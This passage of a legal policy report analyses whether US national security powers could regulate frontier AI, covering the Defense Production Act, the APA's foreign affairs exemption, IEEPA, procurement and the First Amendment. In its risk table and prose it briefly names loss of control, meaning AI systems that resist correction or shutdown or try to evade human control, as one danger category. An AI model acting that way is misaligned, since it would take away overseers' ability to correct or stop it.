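The second Trump administration has considered using the DPA on AI more forcefully. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic during a dispute over safety limits on the military use of the company's models. A Lawfare commentary concluded that Hegseth probably meant Title I, which lets the government compel companies to accept and prioritise its work, and called this a poor fit for an argument about AI guardrails. Trump instead told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's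 tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026).

Like Commerce's export letter in June, a Title I order to Anthropic would probably have avoided OIRA review because it would have bound a single company. It could also have reduced safety by forcing Anthropic to supply a model without restrictions the company thought necessary.

Trump returned to the idea in September, saying that the DPA and other national security laws already let the government rein in AI threats. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that experts warned nobody had tested these laws on frontier models. Later that month the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, speaking at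 the announcement, praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

### A power that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress missed the September 30, 2025, deadline, and those provisions were out of force until November. Congress has since kept them in force through short extensions.

| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
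| Funding law, November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense act, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its update, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), give the dates for the first two extensions. The latest extension is in section 2004 of the stopgap bill, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Sections 705 and 709 are not among the four sections of the DPA that never expire.

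According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies couldn't award new contracts with priority ratings during the 2025 lapse, but the lapse didn't affect work under existing ones. A quarterly reporting duty doesn't easily fit that exception for existing contracts. If the AI rule had been in force, its October 15 deadline would have fallen during the lapse, and developers could have argued that they didn't have to report to BIS. An agency that built a permanent safety regime on section 705 would face that risk at every expiry date.

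In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41-0 for a bill that would renew the DPA for longer, until September 30, 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also expand the definition of national defense, with more emphasis on public health events, and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would make a threat like Hegseth's only slightly harder to carry out, since the President can declare a national emergency. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August.

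In June, House members also tried to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add only the extension to 2031, while Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add the whole modernization bill.

Federal funding also runs out on December 11. At the end of November, Congress still had to pass another stopgap, and the White House had reportedly suggested one lasting until March 31 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Extending the funding would not renew the DPA unless Congress included a separate clause, as it did in September.

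## Would courts treat domestic AI duties as a foreign affairs or military function?

ECRA and the Defense Production Act each replace or remove the ordinary rulemaking procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). An agency that relied on any other statute, such as a future law on AI safety, would have to publish a proposed rule and answer public comments unless an APA exemption applied. One of those exemptions covers military and foreign affairs functions. It resembles the exclusion in Executive Order 12866, but companies can ask a court to enforce its limits.

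The exemption is at the start of section 553 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Rule making*. It covers a rule only "to the extent" that the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function "of the United States". An agency doesn't have to propose an exempt rule, take comments on it, or wait the usual 30 days before it takes effect. The APA's provisions on judicial review still apply, so a developer could argue that the agency had no power to require tests or gave poor reasons for them.

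The words "to the extent" let a court apply the exemption to only part of a rule. Suppose an agency required every frontier developer to test whether its models could help make biological weapons, and attached a classified list of the pathogens to ask about. A court could accept that the list involved a military function and still require the agency to take comments on the duty to test.

### What Congress meant in 1946

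Congress argued about this exemption for years before it passed the APA. Donohue recounts in *The National Security Administrative State* (2026) that Harry Woodring, the secretary of war, wanted an earlier bill to exempt everything his department did, and warned of "a hopeless tangle of red tape". President Roosevelt vetoed that bill, partly because it failed to protect civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury when they did defense work. The APA, passed in 1946, exempts military and foreign affairs functions whichever agency performs them, so Commerce could use the exemption for an AI rule that involved such a function.

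The act doesn't define "foreign affairs function", so judges have relied on two committee reports. The Senate committee wrote that the phrase was "not to be loosely interpreted" to cover anything that extends beyond the country's borders. The phrase was meant for matters that so affect relations with other governments that, for example, public rulemaking would "clearly provoke definitely undesirable international consequences". The House report used nearly the same language and added that the exemptions apply only to the extent that the excepted subject is "clearly and directly involved". Courts later turned each of these phrases into a test.

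In *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception*, Migala argues that both tests are mistakes. The Senate committee gave undesirable consequences as one example of a foreign affairs function, not as a requirement. A January 1945 draft covered only rules in which a military or diplomatic function was "directly involved", but by May the drafters had deleted "directly" and replaced "diplomatic" with "foreign affairs". A judge who requires direct involvement is therefore applying a limit that Congress removed.

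This history helps the government more with exports than with AI testing. Migala wants courts to accept the exemption readily for subjects that have long relied on it, such as visas, and to examine unusual subjects separately. Domestic safety testing would be an unusual subject. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, called the exemption's breadth "unwarranted", but Congress has kept it.

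### The tests that courts apply

People rarely contested the exemption at first. Migala counts six cases that addressed it in substance between 1946 and 1979, and about forty by the end of 2023. The number grew as agencies outside the State Department, especially immigration agencies, began to claim the exemption.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, introduced the undesirable-consequences test in *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980). Iranian militants had taken more than fifty Americans hostage in Tehran, and President Carter had told officials to find and deport Iranian students who had violated their visas. An Iranian national challenged a related immigration directive because officials had issued it without public comment. The court agreed that the foreign affairs exemption applied because the immigration commissioner was carrying out the President's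 foreign policy. But it warned that the exemption would become "distended" if it covered immigration decisions generally.

*Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008) gives the fullest account of what counts as an undesirable consequence. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the government required certain foreign men over 16 to register and give fingerprints. Donohue reports that the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, named three harms that public rulemaking would have caused. Officials might have revealed intelligence by explaining why they considered some countries' citizens a threat. Public debate on that question might have damaged relations with those countries. The delay would have made it harder to gather intelligence and prepare for another attack.

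The clearly-and-directly test comes from *Mast Industries v. Regan* (1984), a dispute over customs rules that determined which imports fell under quotas agreed with other countries. The Court of International Trade refused to limit the exemption to diplomacy or to require proof of undesirable consequences. It upheld the rules because they clearly and directly involved a foreign affairs function, but said judges should read the exemption narrowly and grant it reluctantly.

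Within a year, the appeals court above it was again considering whether giving notice would have undesirable consequences. In *American Association of Exporters and Importers v. United States* (1985), the government had imposed textile quotas without notice. The judges reasoned that 30 days' warning would have worsened the market disruption that had prompted the quotas, presumably because importers would have rushed their goods in before the quotas took effect. They also thought the warning would have hampered the President's conduct of foreign policy.

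The Second Circuit combined the tests in *City of New York v. Permanent Mission of India* (2010). The State Department had exempted some property of foreign missions from city taxes, and the court found the connection to foreign affairs so direct that it didn't need evidence of undesirable consequences. It kept the undesirable-consequences test for rules with a less obvious connection.

An AI company in San Francisco could sue in California, where the Ninth Circuit's undesirable-consequences test applies. It could also sue in Washington, DC, where some district judges ask whether a rule clearly and directly involves foreign affairs and others apply no particular test. The company might choose whichever court seemed more sceptical of the exemption, though the facts of a case have usually mattered more than the test.

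### When the government wins and loses

Courts accept the exemption most readily when a rule carries out an agreement with another government or responds to an acute crisis. In other cases the government has often lost, even on subjects much closer to foreign relations than software testing. In *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the government couldn't justify exempting a rule restricting asylum merely by asserting that the rule might affect international negotiations. In *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* (2020), a district judge in Washington rejected the exemption for another asylum rule. The judge accepted that a rule could touch on foreign affairs or national sovereignty without clearly and directly involving a foreign affairs function. Migala criticises the judge for considering only the rule's effects and not its subject.

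Even the State Department lost a case over the foreign affairs exemption in 2022. It had required people to hold a passport before entering the annual diversity visa lottery, and two applicants told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that they couldn't afford one just to apply. The judge rejected the undesirable-consequences test as having no basis in the statute's text and ruled against the department under the clearly-and-directly test. The court later found that the department had reasonably claimed the exemption, because the law on its scope was "largely undeveloped". An agency with an AI rule would face the same uncertainty.

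A dispute over 3D-printed guns is closer to AI because it concerned digital information that people can use to make weapons. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington state refused the exemption for new State and Commerce rules on exports, mainly because there was no evidence that public comment would have caused trouble abroad. The Ninth Circuit vacated that decision the next year and, according to Migala, strongly suggested that it would have accepted the exemption if it had needed to decide the question. If the government ever had to regulate sending model weights abroad without ECRA, it would have a similar claim to the exemption. Its claim would be much weaker for a domestic duty to test a model, because nothing would cross a border.

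### The guards at the nuclear test site

The best analogy for AI developers comes from the military half of the exemption. *Independent Guard Association of Nevada, Local No. 1 v. O'Leary* (1995), a Ninth Circuit opinion by Judge Schroeder, concerned armed guards at the Nevada Test Site, where the Energy Department researched and tested nuclear explosives. The guards worked for a private contractor, Wackenhut. In October 1990 the department issued a safety order without the full public procedure. The order required the guards to pass laboratory tests, random drug tests and a certification review, and permanently barred anyone who had ever used a hallucinogen. That provision disqualified four employees, and the guards' union sued.

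The department argued that it couldn't safely carry out its weapons work without the order, and the trial judge agreed. The appeals court reversed. It accepted that developing nuclear weapons is a military function even when a civilian department does it, but it focused on the activity the order regulated, which was guarding. Wackenhut's employees did much the same work as security guards anywhere, and the record contained no evidence that the military had ever directly supervised them. If being necessary to a military function were enough, Schroeder wrote, the exemption would also cover cooks, cleaners "and even window washers".

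Most AI developers are further from the military than those guards were. The guards protected nuclear explosives meant for the armed forces, while a developer trains a commercial model in a private data centre, mostly for civilian customers. An agency could respond that testing a model for weapons knowledge is much less ordinary than guarding a gate. It could add that the union conceded that contractors could sometimes perform a military function, and that Schroeder gave making weapons as a likely example. This response would probably succeed for a model that a company built for the armed forces under their supervision. For a chatbot sold to the public, the agency would have to argue that the country can't defend itself unless developers run the tests, which is close to the argument that Schroeder rejected.

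But the developer couldn't win just by showing that it was a private company. In *United States v. Ventura-Melendez* (2003), two fishermen headed towards a Navy firing range despite Coast Guard warnings, then argued that the security zone was invalid because the government had skipped the APA's procedure. The First Circuit upheld the zone, finding it as directly related to military action as choosing targets. A comparable AI rule might forbid a developer from altering a model while the armed forces were using it in combat.

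Donohue reports that in the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission treated its rules for licensing and distributing nuclear material as subject to the APA, but not its weapons programme. Overseeing commercial AI models would look more like licensing private users of nuclear material than building weapons.

### The 2025 determination

The second Trump administration has tried to widen the foreign affairs part of the exemption by declaration. In the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Functions* (March 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that two kinds of government activity are foreign affairs functions under the APA, whichever agency carries them out: controlling people's status, entry and exit, and controlling "the transfer of goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across the country's borders.

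Agencies had already been claiming the exemption more often, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025). But the Center for Immigration Studies' *Rubio Declares Most Immigration Actions Exempt from Federal Notice-and-Comment Requirements* says that before Rubio, no secretary of state had exempted other departments' actions in advance. It argues that the secretary of state is the most appropriate official to make such a declaration, especially when it derives from a presidential order. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought the determination could give BIS additional legal support for changing its rules without proposing them first, although BIS already has a separate exemption under ECRA.

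For AI, "data" and "technology" would cover model weights sent abroad, and "services" might cover foreign customers' remote use of a model. A testing duty that applied before any release, foreign or domestic, would be harder to fit under these terms. An agency could try to describe the tests as a way of deciding which models may be exported, but a rule written on that basis would have little reason to cover a model that only Americans could use.

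Courts may give the determination little weight. In *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, Claussen and Meyer (2025) predict that judges will reject it. They cite *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reading. They suspect the determination is partly meant to make challengers look less likely to win, so that judges hesitate to issue emergency orders against the government. Donohue adds that courts didn't defer to agencies' readings of the APA even before *Loper Bright*, because the APA is a general statute on how agencies behave.

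No court appears to have ruled on the determination, but judges have continued to review the kinds of measures it covers. In June, Judge Sorokin (2026) ruled in *State of California et al. v. Markwayne Mullin et al* for 20 states that challenged a $100,000 payment required of employers seeking new H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers. In August, a judge struck down the suspension of immigrant visas for people from 75 countries, according to PBS's *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas*.

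The government did win one point in the August case. *Biden Judge Blows Up Trump’s 75-Country Visa Freeze* (2026), from the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, reports that the judge held Rubio didn't need public comments on the cable that set the policy, because it was an internal directive to State Department employees. That reasoning doesn't depend on foreign affairs, so it doesn't confirm the determination. It also wouldn't help an agency bind AI companies, since they are not its employees.

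### A duty to test models before release

Suppose Congress had given Commerce the power to require safety tests, and Commerce issued a final rule without taking comments. Its lawyers would probably begin by arguing that a foreign intelligence service might steal a model's weights or use the model to attack American networks, and that the tests would show which models needed the most protection. They could then argue that taking comments would risk the three harms from *Rajah*. Commerce might have to reveal what it knew about foreign weapons programmes to justify the tests publicly. A debate about which countries were stealing models could damage relations with them. And developers might hurry to release their most dangerous models before the comment period ended.

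The danger of a rush to release is the most persuasive of these points, but it is an argument about urgency and would apply equally if every user were American. Commerce could avoid the other two harms by leaving classified evidence out of its public explanation. It did something similar in 2024, when BIS proposed quarterly AI reports, discussed foreign adversaries in general terms and took comments for 30 days. No diplomatic trouble seems to have followed, so Commerce would find it hard to convince a judge that public comment on a testing rule would have definitely undesirable international consequences.

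Commerce would also need evidence from the time it made the rule. In *Zhang v. Slattery* (1995), the Second Circuit rejected the exemption for an asylum rule on people fleeing China's one-child policy, because nothing in the record suggested that public comment would have done harm. The judges noted that the subject had been at the centre of a national debate for more than six months, and people have debated the dangers of AI for much longer than that.

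A developer would argue that the rule regulates what an American company does with its own product on its own premises, without involving any foreign government. A rule meant to prevent catastrophes would also cover accidents and misuse by Americans. And if possible foreign misuse were enough for the exemption, agencies could skip public comment on security rules for chemical plants, water systems and most software, which is the loose reading the Senate committee warned against.

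Commerce could cite Migala's history in reply, which might persuade a judge who gave more weight to the statute's wording than to committee reports. But the wording requires a function "of the United States", and under this rule private companies would do the testing, so the developer would probably win under either legal test.

Commerce would have a much better chance if the rule carried out an international agreement. In *WBEN v. United States* (1968), the Second Circuit accepted the exemption for a Federal Communications Commission order to American radio stations because the order was based on an agreement with Canada. If the United States and another country each promised to test their frontier models, a rule that fulfilled the American promise would be in a similar position, even though it bound only domestic companies. Judging by the asylum cases, negotiations alone would probably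 not be enough.

### Good cause as a fallback

An agency that doubted its foreign affairs claim would probably claim good cause as well. Migala reports that agencies have begun asserting both for the same rule, hoping to double their chances. To use good cause, the agency must publish a finding that public comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, with a brief statement of its reasons. The text of the foreign affairs exemption requires no such statement, but agencies now often provide one because they can't predict which test a court will use.

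The good cause exemption suits an AI emergency better than the foreign affairs exemption because it depends on urgency, not on relations with other governments. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, accepted a good cause claim for aviation rules that let the government revoke the certificates of pilots it considered security threats. If an agency learned that a model due for release next week could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could plausibly argue that even a 30-day comment period was impracticable.

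The same argument would be much weaker for a permanent testing regime that the agency had spent a year drafting. The Senate committee said in 1945 that this exception was not an "escape clause". By "impracticable" it meant that public rulemaking would unavoidably prevent the agency from doing its job. People who worry about catastrophic AI often expect the danger to arrive within years but can't give a date. That may justify a rule, but it doesn't show that the country can't wait another 60 days for it.

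An agency could improve its chances by issuing a temporary rule for models close to release and taking comments on a permanent one in the meantime.

### What happens to the rule if the claim fails

The APA directs courts to set aside a rule that an agency made without following the required procedure. The agency can then start again with a proposal, but developers can release models without the tests until it finishes the new rule.

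Judges can decide such claims quickly, because they may need only the published rule and the law. In a case about immigration appeals, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) called the notice-and-comment claim a "narrow legal issue". Five organisations sued on February 26, and the judge issued an opinion on March 8, the day before the rule was due to take effect. A large AI developer could afford lawyers who would work at least as fast.

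Courts sometimes leave an unlawful rule in force while the agency corrects its mistake. In *EPIC v. Department of Homeland Security* (2011), the appeals court in Washington held that the Transportation Security Administration should have taken public comments before it adopted body scanners as its main way to screen airline passengers. The judges let the scanning continue because stopping it would have disrupted an essential security operation, and the agency didn't issue its final rule until 2016. An agency with an AI testing rule could ask for the same treatment, but it would have to persuade a judge that suspending the tests would be dangerous.

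OIRA's deadlines allow a rough estimate of when skipping public comment is worth the risk. Skipping it would cut the process from 240 days to 90, as it does for BIS's interim final rules. If a judge then blocked the rule immediately and the agency had to start again, it would finish on day 330, 90 days later than if it had taken comments from the start. On these figures, skipping comment saves time on average only if the agency has more than a 37.5 percent chance of winning in court. The chance looks lower than that for a domestic testing duty that relied on the foreign affairs exemption alone.

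## Which catastrophic AI risks could national security powers reach?

An exemption from OIRA review or public comment removes a step from rulemaking, but it doesn't give an agency the power to regulate. An agency using a national security exemption would still need a statute that authorises the duty it wants to impose.

Whether a national security power applies depends on the type of danger. A foreign state might steal a model's weights. Foreign users might misuse a model that an American company offers online. Someone inside the United States might use a model to make a weapon or attack a computer network. A model might cause a disaster by accident, for example while running part of a power grid. Or a developer might lose control of a system that resists correction or shutdown.

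Besides export controls and the Defense Production Act (DPA), the government has three relevant powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Rules on foreign technology supply chains let the Commerce Department block products from adversary countries. Procurement law lets agencies set terms for what they buy.

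| Danger | Export controls | DPA | IEEPA sanctions | Supply-chain rules | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by a foreign state | Licence to send weights abroad | Report on security | Ban on dealing with the thief | Ban on risky foreign equipment | Security terms for suppliers |
| Foreign misuse | Licence for foreign access, if access is an export | Report on test results | Ban on serving named people or countries | Little | Terms for suppliers |
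| Domestic help with weapons or cyberattacks | Little | Report on test results | Little | Ban on adversaries' models | Tests of models the government buys |
| Accidents | Nothing clear | Report, if tied to defense | Nothing clear | Ban on adversaries' models | Tests of models the government buys |
| Loss of control | Nothing clear | Report, on a broad reading | Nothing clear | Ban on adversaries' models | Tests of models the government buys |

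Only the DPA addresses all five dangers and could bind every large American developer, but it lets the government require reports, not stop a release.

An export licence requirement doesn't by itself oblige a company to protect its model weights, because a company robbed by a foreign spy hasn't exported anything. This limits export controls even against theft, the risk where they look strongest. The AI Diffusion Rule partly solved this by making security a condition of sending weights abroad without a licence, but a developer that didn't send its weights abroad could ignore that condition.

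### Emergency economic powers

To use IEEPA, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The President can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses this power to run most US sanctions.

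The government has already applied IEEPA to AI. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. Since January 2025 the Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems.

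IEEPA may work better than export controls against foreign misuse, because it covers services and other transactions as well as exports. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review. OFAC could therefore forbid American companies to provide AI models to a named foreign laboratory without showing that a chatbot's reply exports the model. But OFAC has no direct equivalent of BIS's is-informed letter.

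The Berman Amendment, which Legion LegalTech cited in its lawsuit, would limit any such ban. This part of IEEPA protects "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on it to block restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, because the app's users were exchanging such materials. An AI company could make the same argument about a model's answers, but it may be weaker for computer code for an attack, which resembles a film less than a TikTok video does.

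The supply-chain rules come from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019 under IEEPA. Commerce can use them to ban technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, and in 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. It could try to ban a Chinese AI model in the same way, and could include the risk of accidents among its reasons. This is the clearest power in the table to stop people in the United States from using a model. But it doesn't extend to a purely American product, and a ban would be hard to enforce against a model whose weights Americans had already downloaded.

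### What the government can require as a customer

Procurement works on American companies and doesn't require a foreign threat, which makes it almost the reverse of IEEPA. An agency can refuse to buy a model unless the developer has tested it for accidents or for attempts to evade human control. But a developer might sell the government a carefully tested version and offer the public a different one.

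A government can also use its buying power against a developer's safety limits. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that began with the company's restrictions on military use of its models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that an appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

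None of these powers plainly authorises a general safety standard for models that Americans build and use within the United States.

### The best case that the power already exists

A government lawyer who wanted to dispute that conclusion could start with export controls. BIS could require a licence for all foreign access to frontier models, then waive it for any developer that tested its models to a stated standard. A developer that couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, as Anthropic couldn't in June 2026, would probably have to meet that standard for its American product too.

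This could produce something close to a domestic safety rule, but only if remote use counts as an export, which is doubtful. A developer could also avoid the rule by verifying its users' citizenship and serving only Americans. And the rule would apply too late if a developer lost control of a model while using it internally, before offering it to anyone.

BIS could try to regulate that earlier stage through a developer's foreign researchers, since showing them model weights is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein warns that such a control would make it very difficult for American companies to hire the foreign talent they depend on. It would also be an odd way to prevent accidents, because it would not restrict a company with only American staff.

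ECRA also requires the President to control Americans' activities anywhere in the world, even when nothing is exported, if they relate to "specific" nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain other military matters. Commerce could argue that running a chatbot that coaches people in making a pathogen is such an activity. That argument is serious when the developer knows its model is helping with a particular weapon. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that might someday help someone make one, and it doesn't cover accidents or loss of control.

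The DPA could reach the most risks. Title I lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the President considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. A president might treat large computing clusters as facilities and let developers train on them only if they tested the resulting models. Such a rule could address all five dangers before a model existed.

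But before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without significant disruption. Advanced chips may well be scarce, but the President would have difficulty justifying the scheme because it would ration them to make models safer, and Congress wrote Title I to make sure that the armed forces got their supplies.

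IEEPA covers property in which a foreign national has an interest, so a lawyer could also argue that it reaches the many AI companies with foreign investors. For example, the Japanese company SoftBank is a large shareholder in OpenAI. But shareholders don't normally own a company's assets, and the President would still need to identify a threat from abroad. A flaw that an American company introduced into its own model would not obviously qualify.

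National security powers therefore come closer to covering the risks from weapons than those from accidents and loss of control. To address accidents and loss of control, the government would have to use a law about trade or military supply to regulate product safety.

### Major questions and Loper Bright

Courts have grown less willing to accept that kind of reinterpretation. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), rejecting a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal under a little-used section of the Clean Air Act.

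*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that, under the major questions doctrine, Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license frontier models. Requiring a licence to train or release models would let the agency decide which products one of the country's largest industries could sell. BIS claimed much less power when it proposed requiring quarterly reports in 2024, so its proposal was less likely to raise a major question.

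The government would reply that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to national security. Justice Kavanaugh gave that view some support in a 2025 opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, writing that the Court had not applied the doctrine in national security or foreign policy cases. In February 2026, however, the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't let the President impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine despite the tariffs' connection to foreign affairs, and the other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. A president who relied on a few general words in IEEPA or the DPA to license domestic AI would have to overcome both approaches.

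*Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of statutes, would affect the two main statutes differently. A company could use it to challenge a DPA rule, because the DPA still allows judicial review under the APA. The government would respond that Congress can still give an agency discretion under *Loper Bright* through words such as "appropriate", which the DPA uses. A judge would then decide how far that discretion extended and whether the agency had used it reasonably.

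Commerce's use of ECRA is harder to challenge because ECRA excludes review under the APA, the statute on which *Loper Bright* rests. A company could still ask a court to stop officials from acting wholly outside their powers. But in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court said such claims rarely succeed, calling them "essentially a Hail Mary pass". So Commerce might be able to enforce a doubtful reading of ECRA for some time, even if a judge deciding the question independently would reject it.

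### Is a model speech?

A developer could also argue that a licence requirement violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. ECRA doesn't block such constitutional claims. The outcome may differ for a model's training algorithms, weights and outputs.

In the leading dispute over code, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel protected his source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not extend this protection to all software. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. Two other appeals courts, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), treated code as speech but gave the government more leeway to regulate what the code does.

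Mark and Scher infer from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights. People don't communicate ideas to each other through trillions of numbers, and weights serve as instructions to a machine. The distinction is reasonable, though a developer that published its weights for researchers to study would have a stronger First Amendment claim than one that kept them secret.

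A model's answers are harder to classify. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them as the user's speech rather than the model's. They also note that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Even if a model's answers are speech, the government may be able to require a licence. Mark and Scher think courts would treat such a scheme as an administrative prior restraint, a permit system that can be lawful with proper safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt judicial review. A permanent system that, like Commerce's June controls on Anthropic, allowed no appeal would be easier to challenge in court.

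Classifying AI research would face a stricter test. Mark and Scher compare classification to an order forbidding a newspaper to publish, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A warning that a research paper might contribute to a dangerous model in several years would probably not meet that test.

TikTok's later history suggests that a specific statute also helps the government here. After judges blocked the IEEPA restrictions, Congress passed a 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law against a First Amendment challenge, relying on the danger that China would collect Americans' data.

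### Bills that would extend these powers

Most of the active bills in Congress would strengthen controls on foreign access to chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). A companion bill was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July.

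The House bill requires a finding that use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that remote access occurs when a foreign person uses an item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The provider must have been at least negligent about whether this was happening. BIS would decide which items, countries and uses to control.

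That definition might cover a chat with a model, since software can be a controlled item, or even a foreign student in California using a server in Virginia. But the sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting chips they can't buy. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If Congress adopted a version limited to rented computing power, the dispute over access to models would remain.

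Three other bills are close to being added to the annual defense act, which Congress has not yet passed. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3, 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
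- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, after giving partner countries 150 days to align their controls.

A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Two House members introduced it in June, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These measures could slow foreign rivals in developing dangerous models, but they would not require American developers to make their models safer.

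Proposals to license American models go much further. Mark and Scher examine a system that could require developers to get government approval before training a model, releasing its weights or letting customers use it online. They draw on the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, where companies must first demonstrate safety. They worry that ordinary administrative procedure would be too slow for AI, so they want Congress to give the licensing agency flexible powers.

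Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism, only days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's own models. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a permanent AI security review agency with new emergency powers and safeguards against industry capture.

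Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would address much of the domestic gap. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Energy Department covering loss of control as well as misuse by adversaries. A developer that deployed an advanced model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill.

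## Which checks remain if OIRA review is skipped?

In July 2026, BIS let the government of the United Arab Emirates and a list of approved companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS labelled the rule "not significant" in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), so it needed no OIRA review and BIS did not have to repeal ten existing rules. ECRA exempted the rule from public comment, which also removed the requirement for a small-business analysis. The only economic estimate in BIS's list of rulemaking requirements was that the rule would reduce paperwork by about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours and $950.

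Several other statutes require agencies to report or analyse their rules, and none of them depends on Executive Order 12866. Calling a rule a national security measure removes only some of these duties.

### Reporting rules to Congress

The Congressional Review Act (CRA), passed in 1996, requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast-track procedure for overturning it. A resolution of disapproval needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* explains. If the resolution succeeds, the rule is void, and the agency can't issue another in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

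A security purpose doesn't exempt a rule from the Congressional Review Act (CRA). The act takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) but not the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the APA but doesn't mention the CRA. BIS sends export rules to Congress. *S. J. Res. 112* (2026), which Elizabeth Warren and six other Democrats introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would overturn one of them, a one-year suspension of a rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

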